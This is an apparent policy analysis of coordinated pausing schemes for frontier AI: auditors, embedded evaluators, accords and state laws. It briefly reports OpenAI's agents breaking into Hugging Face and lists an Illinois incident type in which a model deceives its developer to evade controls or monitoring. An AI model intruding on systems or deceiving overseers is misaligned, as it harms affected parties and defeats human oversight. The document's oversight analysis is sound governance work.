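The case for a single auditor assumes that no competitors will appear, but auditing is profitable, and only a law would stop other firms from entering the business. A developer wants an auditor that is credible enough to satisfy the public and lenient enough to accept the developer's own view of its model. If several firms compete for a developer's business, some may offer easier tests, and stricter firms may lose clients until they do the same.

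The first part of this prediction has largely come true. In March 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR, which then had 20 employees, as the only safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with at least six outside evaluators between them. One was Faculty, the specialist AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm close to the kind of large company that Alaga and Schuett expected to enter the market.

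This variation answers part of the objection. The scheme still works with more than one auditor, because a failure found by any of them stops all the developers. A company with a lenient auditor therefore can't escape a pause triggered by another auditor's findings.

How much this helps depends on how many models have the dangerous capability. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a strict auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the capability and a lenient one has a 30% chance. If five developers' models all have it, and four of the five use lenient auditors, the chance that at least one auditor detects it is:

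1 − (0.2 × 0.7^4) ≈ 95%

This assumes that the auditors' errors are independent. But a new capability will probably appear first in the leading developer's model, where only that developer's auditor can find it. If the leader has chosen a lenient auditor, the chance of detection is 30%, however strict the other auditors are. The leader also has the most to lose from a pause, so it has the strongest reason to choose a lenient auditor.

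The variation does not remove this incentive. It also doesn't specify which auditor would permit resumption, and developers would presumably prefer the most lenient one. Fixed minimum tests would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Alaga and Schuett mention that the auditors could be licensed private regulators, which would make the arrangement similar to a regulatory market and require government involvement.

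Changing who pays the auditor would deal with part of the problem. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It therefore wouldn't lose fees over a strict finding, but it could lose its access, which an evaluator needs at least as much as money.

METR has openly acknowledged this pressure. In its 2026 pilot with four developers, it let any company withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR designed the process this way partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

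METR and Redwood Research faced similar pressure when they investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their findings, as METR did in the pilot. Both cases show that a non-profit can feel some of the pressure that a paid auditor would, though neither shows that an evaluator passed a dangerous model.

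### An auditor that its clients can sue

An auditor that orders a pause also takes a legal risk. Its client may sue for lost profits, claiming the test was faulty or the auditor misapplied the threshold. Rivals that had to pause could sue too, and any of these developers could challenge the conditions for resuming. Financial firms fight long, expensive court cases over restrictions on their business, and AI developers can easily afford to do the same.

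A developer's losses from a pause could be far larger than its auditor's funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, a large amount for a non-profit. If a pause cost one developer $1 billion, that loss would be about 14 times as large. Even a weak legal claim might frighten an auditor of that size, so the threat of being sued could make it lenient before anyone went to court.

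Nobody appears to have answered this objection in detail. Felstead's analysis covers whether the arrangement breaks competition law, not whether an auditor owes damages to its clients. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for protection from retaliation, but the letter is not about auditors that can order pauses.

The contracts could solve part of this problem. Every developer could agree not to sue over a pause that the auditor ordered in good faith, and to pause first and take any dispute to arbitration. These clauses would deter many claims, but courts don't always enforce waivers, particularly in cases of serious negligence, and the clauses wouldn't bind customers or investors who lost money. If they protected the auditor only when it ordered a pause, it might become too quick to order one. Protecting it from claims over honest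 mistakes whether or not it orders a pause seems better, but a developer would give up a great deal by agreeing to that.

### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR comes closest to being a mutual auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought it was the only organisation able to do the job. Beth Barnes had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Her team, now METR, became independent of the Alignment Research Center in December 2023. At first it had only informal arrangements with developers.

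METR has since tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, often before release. In 2026 these included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement, which is possible because anyone can download the models. A mutual auditor could therefore detect a danger in some models whose developers had never signed a contract, though it couldn't make those developers pause.

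The 2026 pilot was more ambitious because METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to much unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. Each company could withhold its own confidential information, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

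This arrangement provides much of the testing that Alaga and Schuett wanted, but none of the enforcement. The companies took part voluntarily and could leave at any time. METR could not stop their work, and its public report was not designed to warn quickly that one company's model had failed.

A quick warning would also conflict with METR's confidentiality policy. The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and covers unpublished access to models and relationships with developers (METR, 2026). Developers need assurance of confidentiality before they will share anything. But without a clause permitting notification, METR could learn of a danger at one company and be unable to tell another with a similar model.

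The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. As a government body, it doesn't depend on developers' fees, which removes one reason to be lenient. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The institute can publish what it finds, but it is not a regulator and cannot order or lift a pause.

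### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In principle, they could supply a lot of information about compliance that the mutual auditor lacks, because someone inside a company can find out whether a training run has stopped.

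Anthropic went further in keeping this promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the withheld information.

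The arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the system look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and they work for an authority with legal powers. Neither account mentions any power for METR to warn rivals privately or to order a pause. METR could warn them by publishing, but that may be slow, since its two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November.

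METR also has no access to details of Anthropic's model architecture. Withholding them is an understandable way to protect trade secrets, but architecture is one of the features Alaga and Schuett would use to decide whether two models are similar. A mutual auditor with the same restriction would have to rely more on what the models can do to judge similarity.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work, whereas it has discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own money. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. The evaluators' letter argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, and Accenture doesn't meet this standard. Faculty won't necessarily be lenient, but Accenture has more at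 stake than the fee for one audit.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell well short of what Altman had promised. The projects are short pilots with limited access to staff, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

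Their terms vary a lot. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

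The restriction on Transluce would be especially damaging in a coordinated scheme, because rivals most need to hear about a dangerous model before its release. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' research team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticisms of access largely match Zvi's.

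METR now works inside two competing developers, which is the closest anyone has come to Alaga and Schuett's arrangement. The companies' fear of leaks could still end this. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could send separate teams and let a few senior staff compare their findings. If it applied to whole organisations, it would rule out a mutual auditor with embedded staff. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that no complete ban on organisations took effect, but keeping the teams apart could still prevent the comparison that a coordinated pause depends on.

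### The White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump on 29 September makes outside auditing more widespread but does not give them a shared auditor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord includes SpaceXAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

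An external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls and monitoring work as intended. This differs from testing whether a model is too dangerous to develop, so a company could pass the audit while its model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. But the companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually make their auditors' results easier to compare.

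On 3 December, after officials and the companies met and set dates, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA (2026) reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so the first auditors may have to start by judging each company against its own rules.

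The table compares these arrangements with the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Can it warn rivals? | Can it order or lift a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual auditor, as proposed | The developers, who must agree on one | Not specified | Yes, privately and immediately | Yes |
| METR's 2026 pilot | Each company, by agreeing to take part | METR's funders | Only through its public report | No |
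| UK AI Security Institute | Each company, by voluntary agreement | The British government | By publishing its findings | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | By publishing, with some redactions | No announced power |
| Faculty inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms unsettled in October | No announced power |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others | By publishing, within limits that vary | No announced power |
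| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company | No announced power | No announced power |

The easiest power to add would be notification. Anthropic and OpenAI could each amend their agreements with METR to let it tell the other company, in confidence, that a model had failed a specified test. Neither company would have to promise to pause, so this would be a much smaller commitment than the contract Alaga and Schuett proposed. The second company could then run the same test on its own models before the first published anything, though a warning alone would not produce a coordinated pause.

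## Variant four: a legal duty to test and pause

The fourth variant is a pausing requirement, a legal duty that developers cannot opt out of, whereas a mutual auditor has only the powers that developers give it by contract. A developer that dislikes the contract's terms can refuse to sign.

### What the law would require

In the version that Alaga and Schuett sketch, each developer must hire an external auditor to test all its frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, the developer must pause certain kinds of work and immediately notify a regulator, which alerts the other developers. The auditor investigates with the developer's help and under the regulator's supervision, then recommends when work may resume, but the regulator decides. The regulator can also investigate companies and fine those that break the rules.

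This split between auditor and regulator eases a problem with the mutual auditor, whose clients might sue it over an expensive pause. Here a statute requires the pause, and a public body gives permission to resume. A developer could still claim that the auditor ran the test badly, but it would have less reason to blame the auditor for the pause itself.

The other developers' duties are less clear. The law "requires" the first developer to pause, but the regulator alerts the rest by "asking them to also suspend similar activities", and a company can refuse a request. In the paper's overview of the four variants, however, the regulator also enforces the coordinated pause, which suggests that Alaga and Schuett meant an order, not a request.

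If rivals may refuse to pause, this variant gives them a reliable warning but leaves the coordinated pause as voluntary as in the first variant. They might also lose some of the antitrust protection that comes with a legal duty. If rivals must pause, the regulator has to stop companies whose own models have not failed any test. It would need to show that those models are similar to the failed one, without an agreed definition of similarity, and the companies would probably challenge the decision in court.

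One possible compromise would require a rival that receives the alert to run the failed test on its own models within, say, two weeks, and to pause if it missed the deadline or a model failed. This is weaker than the paper's coordinated pause, because the rival would keep working while it waited for its results. But a court would probably find the duty easier to accept, because it would rest on evidence about the rival's own model.

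### Using powers that regulators already have

Passing a law takes time, so Alaga and Schuett suggest that regulators could try to enforce a pause with existing powers. Their example is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 2023 investigation of OpenAI. They think that the FTC or another regulator might plausibly step in if the public learned that a model had failed its evaluations, and that the threat of legal liability would encourage developers to pause.

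Relying on the FTC's existing powers would be quick, but they fit the problem badly. The agency enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that publicly promised to pause and secretly carried on may well have deceived its customers. It is harder to see how a company has broken the ban if it never made a promise and hasn't released the model. Existing powers therefore work best against companies that have made commitments, which gives others a reason not to make any.

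The FTC would also need to learn of the failure, but this variant doesn't require anyone to report a failed test, warn rivals or ask permission before resuming.

### Regulatory markets

The other variation is a regulatory market, an idea that Alaga and Schuett take from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the overall goals and licenses private regulators, which choose the methods. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. In Alaga and Schuett's version, that regulator tests the models, orders a pause when one fails, oversees the investigation and approves the restart. The government supervises the private regulators and can influence them through policy and incentives.

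This approach is attractive because the government doesn't need to match the companies' technical expertise. It only has to judge whether the private regulators are doing their job, though that is hard without some expertise of its own.

Regulatory markets share the main weakness of competing auditors, which is that developers will prefer the lenient ones. A government can at least revoke a licence, which is a stronger remedy than any in a purely private scheme. This variation also returns the decision to pause to a private firm, which gives up some of the democratic control that makes a legal duty attractive.

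### Why the authors want a law eventually

Alaga and Schuett expect compliance to be highest under this variant, because a regulator can demand information and punish companies that withhold it. It is also the only one of the four variants in which someone with a democratic mandate takes part in the decision to pause. Alaga and Schuett think the government has to be involved if a model seriously threatens public safety.

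Later events have made legitimacy a more pressing concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company in that position has an interest in where the limits are set.

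Alaga and Schuett see four main problems with the legal variant. The most obvious is that legislation is slow. The first American duty to hire an outside auditor, in Illinois, begins in January 2028, more than four years after their paper. The Illinois law doesn't require developers to pause.

They also worry that developers will lobby for weak rules and capture the regulator. Some critics fear a different kind of capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules only firms with large legal teams can afford would let incumbents shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei said nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch AI off. A high size threshold reduces the danger to small companies but doesn't address the concern about officials.

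A regulator might also decline to enforce the law because the government of the day expects it to be friendly to industry. If the Illinois attorney general did so, nobody else could enforce the state's new AI law, which gives private parties no right to sue, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

The last problem is that terms like "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" are hard to define in a way that will stay accurate. Legislators have dealt with the first term by setting thresholds for training compute. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they will miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below them. The American laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds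 for dangerous capabilities.

Alaga and Schuett still conclude that the law should eventually require developers to run evaluations and pause if a model fails them. They urge policymakers, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, to seriously consider such a requirement.

### How far the EU's AI Act goes

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over a dangerous model than any other law enacted by December 2026. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers may do the whole evaluation themselves, but it must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

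Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A pausing requirement could likewise back Alaga and Schuett's "asking" with fines for rivals that refuse to pause.

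However, the Commission has to decide to act, because a failed test doesn't trigger a pause automatically. Its power to restrict or recall a model concerns the European market, so it probably couldn't use that power to halt a training run in California. Articles 92 and 93 don't require the Commission to warn a developer's rivals.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, goes further on pauses by individual developers. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by their own criteria.

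### What the American states require

Three states have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonised and suggests that together they amount to a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three.

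The Illinois law is largely similar to the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must publish a framework for managing risk, issue a transparency report before deploying a new model, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. According to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of a model.

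These duties are closer to the first variant's public commentary period than to the fourth variant. The states have made much of the publication compulsory, but a company may still release the model regardless of what outsiders say.

The laws could nevertheless make some promises to pause enforceable. The California and Illinois laws both require large developers to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. If a developer promised in its framework to pause after a failed evaluation but carried on, it would be breaking the law. However, the developer writes the framework and can revise it.

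A developer can also keep its promise in a different document from the one it writes to comply with the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and describes one as being for the law and the other as "for real". This may be a sensible way to avoid legal risk over ambitious commitments, but a state may then be unable to enforce the commitments people care about most.

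Illinois added a new requirement, an annual audit by an independent third party, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer ran the tests in its framework without testing the model, and a developer with low standards could pass by following them faithfully.

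Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives these deadlines, which would be fast enough for a coordinated pause. The trouble is what counts as an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* lists four kinds:

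- somebody obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The Illinois list of reportable incidents does not include a failed dangerous-capability evaluation, and the fourth kind of incident excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the Illinois definition, although Alaga and Schuett wanted this kind of finding to start a coordinated pause.

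Adding failed evaluations to the list would be a small change to the text, but the state would also need a duty to tell other developers about them. Under the current rules, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state report contains aggregated information about incidents, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A rival is unlikely to learn from this report that it should stop work on a particular model. However, requiring developers to report failures would give them another reason to choose easy tests.

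The penalties would need to change as well. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. A $3 million fine is a little over two days' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about half an hour's revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. Fines of this size may get a company to file its reports on time, but they would not make it give up a profitable model. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the larger company $1.5 billion.

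### Does SB 813 create a regulatory market?

California passed two more AI laws in September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 resembles a regulatory market in that a state agency will approve private organisations to assess AI models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls them independent verification organisations.

By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply and what qualifications they need. It must consider whether they have the technical expertise to assess a model's risks and can stay independent of the companies they assess. A verification organisation may accept payment from a developer at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

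This is close to the licensing half of a regulatory market. The other half, a requirement that developers buy the service, is missing. The act states that it does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. It also gives these organisations no power to order a pause or approve a restart. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

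Earlier versions of the bill were closer to the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) reports that the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by models that a designated private body had certified. This immunity would have given developers a strong reason to buy oversight, though not a duty to do so. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that by January 2026 the bill also provided for a state AI safety commission. The enacted text contains neither the immunity nor the commission, and it makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

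Dropping the immunity made the law less like a regulatory market but probably safer. Immunity would have made certificates so valuable that developers would have looked for lenient certifiers.

A minor provision may be useful for coordinated pausing. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They would be free to discuss a common danger threshold. But the standards wouldn't be binding, and the act's minimum criteria for auditors concern models "in operation", whereas a pause during training depends on testing a model before then.

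The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to MLex (2026). An earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California has set rules for auditors before deciding which audits to require, while Illinois has required an audit. A legislature that combined the two approaches would have most of a regulatory market, but it would still need to give its private regulators the power to stop work.

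The table compares the enacted laws with the pausing requirement in Alaga and Schuett's paper.

| Law | Must an outsider test the model? | Must the developer stop after a failure? | Must rivals be told and stop? | Who permits a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement, as proposed | Yes | Yes | They must be told; the regulator "asks" them to stop | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |
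| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can test it | Only if the Commission intervenes | No | No set procedure |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if its own framework requires it | No | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only if its own framework requires it | No | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; an outsider audits compliance | Only if its own framework requires it | No | The developer |
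| California SB 813 | No; assessment is voluntary | No | No | Not covered |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates auditors | No | No | Not covered |

None of these laws is a pausing requirement. The column on rivals covers the one feature that separates coordinated pausing from ordinary safety regulation, and no legislature has adopted that feature, even in a weak form.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026. The bill introduced in July to protect coordinated delays from antitrust claims would permit a pause but not require one. MLex, in discussing future audit rules, also mentions a bipartisan House bill from July whose sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

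Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter measure, a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as aiming to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". The ban differs from coordinated pausing in the same way as the Future of Life Institute's moratorium, except that it would have no end date. It would also require someone to test whether a model is too powerful to control, preferably before the model is finished, and that is at least as hard as defining a danger threshold.

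Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. His administration has so far relied on the voluntary White House accord.

A federal law could also make a legal duty to pause less likely. If Congress passed modest transparency rules and barred states from regulating the same subject, California could not later add a pausing requirement to SB 53. Lotz reports that Amodei argues a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Illinois has taken a more cooperative approach and, according to Morrison Foerster, will identify federal rules at least as strict as its own on incident reports, risk reduction and audits. It has a process for accepting compliance with those rules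 instead of its own.

### The powers Amodei has proposed

Amodei has proposed a two-stage plan, the most detailed from the head of a frontier developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft, which an authority must approve before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

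He left open whether a public agency or authorised private organisations should do the testing, and called the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. Developers would have to undergo the tests, which would make this a real regulatory market, unlike SB 813. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which partly answers Le Pogam, though he doesn't specify them in the essay.

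Anthropic's accompanying proposal addresses the worry about lenient auditors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping". In the invented example used for competing auditors, the lenient auditor had a 30% chance of detecting a problem and the strict one had an 80% chance. If an agency assigned one of the two at random, the chance would rise from 30% to 55%. Ratings might then push the lenient auditor to improve or leave.

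Amodei went further on 30 November, with five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and "pacing the frontier". Common Dreams reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The risk assessments would cover a stage that Alaga and Schuett largely passed over.

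The thresholds come closest to a pausing requirement because they would restrict development as well as release. A company that had not met the standard could not proceed, much as a paused developer in Alaga and Schuett's scheme waits until it reaches the safety threshold.

The speed limit would instead require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If a company trained two such models a year, a 90-day rule would keep its newest model out of that research for about half the year, compared with about 8% under Anthropic's current 14-day rule. The company could still use older models in the meantime. Like Anthropic's rule, the wait would apply whether or not a model failed a test, so it would catch some dangers that evaluations miss but also delay harmless models.

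If the agency can extend the wait, a public body has some say over when a company may proceed, which is one of the powers missing from every law in the table. But this power covers only one use of the model, and the company could presumably still sell access to the model unless the government blocked the release.

Critics doubt that the testing and reporting rules would have much force. thezvi notes that the main developers already test their models and hire outside testers, so a law requiring this would change little unless it specified what happens after a bad result. He also suspects that xAI or Meta could satisfy a duty to publish risk reports without revealing much. The June proposal partly meets these objections by letting the government act on a bad result, but it doesn't require action, so a reluctant administration could ignore an alarming report. An automatic pause after a failed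 test, with the regulator deciding only when it ends, would be harder to avoid.

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that companies that comply with the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. His position conflicts with the original SB 813, which offered protection from liability in exchange for compliance. Continued liability would give a developer some reason to stop after a bad test result even if the regulator does not intervene.

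Under the five principles, as Common Dreams summarises them, each company would face the same rules and stop when its own model fell short. None of the principles would make it stop because a competitor's model had failed. This may remove much of the competitive pressure, since rivals could not overtake a paused company without meeting the same thresholds. But if one company's test caught a danger that another's had missed, the regulator would still have to pass on the warning.

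## Who detects, declares and enforces: the four variants compared

Passing on a warning is one of five jobs that someone has to do in a coordinated pause. Alaga and Schuett list who does each of them in an overview table. In plain words, it comes down to this:

| Job | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Pausing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The developer, an outside body or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
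| Who tells the other developers | Nobody directly; they read what the developer publishes | The developer whose model failed | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who checks compliance and punishes breaches | Nobody; there is only public pressure and whistleblowing | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The auditor | The regulator, which can impose fines |
| Who investigates the failure | The developer, an outside body or both | The developer, an outside body or both | The auditor, with the developers' cooperation | The auditor, with the developers' cooperation and under the regulator's supervision |
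| Who permits resumption | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

The original table has 14 rows, and seven of them are the same for every variant, including the result that triggers a pause and the kinds of work that must stop. The other seven all cover who holds a power, and three of those cover who monitors and enforces at different steps. On paper, then, the variants differ only in who can make a pause happen, and a legal duty would catch no more dangers and stop no more work than a voluntary pause.

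The table has no row for who declares a pause, because a failed test is supposed to start one automatically. In practice, whoever decides that a result counts as a failure has the power to declare a pause. The table also has no row for who decides which models are similar, which matters a lot in the following invented case.

### The first day

Developer A's newest model fails a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. B and C are each training a model with a similar architecture, size and amount of computing power. C accepts that its model is similar to A's, but B says its own is not, because it removed most virology papers from the training data. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by architecture, size, computing power and training data. B's model is similar to A's on the first three, but training data is arguably the most relevant to biological weapons, so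 B may well be right.

Under voluntary pausing, only A and anyone it hired to run the test know about the failure on the first day. B and C find out only if A publishes the result. Concealment is the most likely way for this variant to fail, since A breaks no promise or law by keeping quiet.

Under a pausing agreement, developer A must notify developers B and C, and the outside tester also knows whether there is anything to report. A mutual auditor knows the result as soon as A does and can warn B and C the same day.

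Under a pausing requirement, A must tell the regulator immediately, and the regulator then alerts the others. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal rules would give companies 15 days to report a serious security incident. If a pausing law instead set that deadline for reporting failed tests, B could train for another two weeks before the regulator heard about A's failed test.

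All this assumes that A discovers the danger by testing for it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained July's break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. When a danger first appears as an incident, the developer may not be the first to know. None of the four variants gives the victim a way to start a pause.

### When B refuses to stop

Under voluntary pausing, nobody can make B stop, and B risks little more than criticism if it continues. The risk is greater if B sells shares to the public and falsely claims to have paused. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post sceptical of Anthropic's delay to its next model, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something. But B can avoid this legal risk by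 saying nothing about its plans.

A pausing agreement is most likely to fail when a developer disputes whether it applies. B can argue that its model isn't covered, without openly breaking the contract. An arbitrator has to settle this, and B's point about training data is strong enough to prolong the dispute for weeks. B gains from every delay if the contract lets it carry on in the meantime, but has reason to want a quick ruling if it must pause first. It risks a contractual penalty only if it loses and still carries on.

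A mutual auditor can shorten the dispute by running the failed test on B's unfinished model, which its contract already allows. If that model fails too, B must stop, whether or not the two models are similar. If it passes, B has a stronger case for continuing, but not a conclusive one, because a half-trained model may acquire the ability later. The auditor could reasonably let B continue while repeating the test at intervals, although Alaga and Schuett don't propose this option.

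Under a pausing requirement, B risks a fine if the law lets the regulator order it to stop rather than only ask. B would probably challenge the order in court. A regulator also has better ways to establish the facts than a private auditor, which cannot compel its clients to testify. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, another blog post, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) plans to compel testimony about this year's incidents from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR.

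C also takes a risk by stopping. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists private litigation and directors' duties to their company among the risks of slowing down together. Unless the law requires the pause, C's lawyers might therefore worry more about C pausing than B's lawyers do about B refusing.

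### Whether an auditor can compel a pause

According to the overview table, the mutual auditor enforces the pause if it decides that B's model is similar and B carries on anyway. But the table mentions contractual penalties only for the pausing agreement. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that a company can often pay damages instead of keeping its promise.

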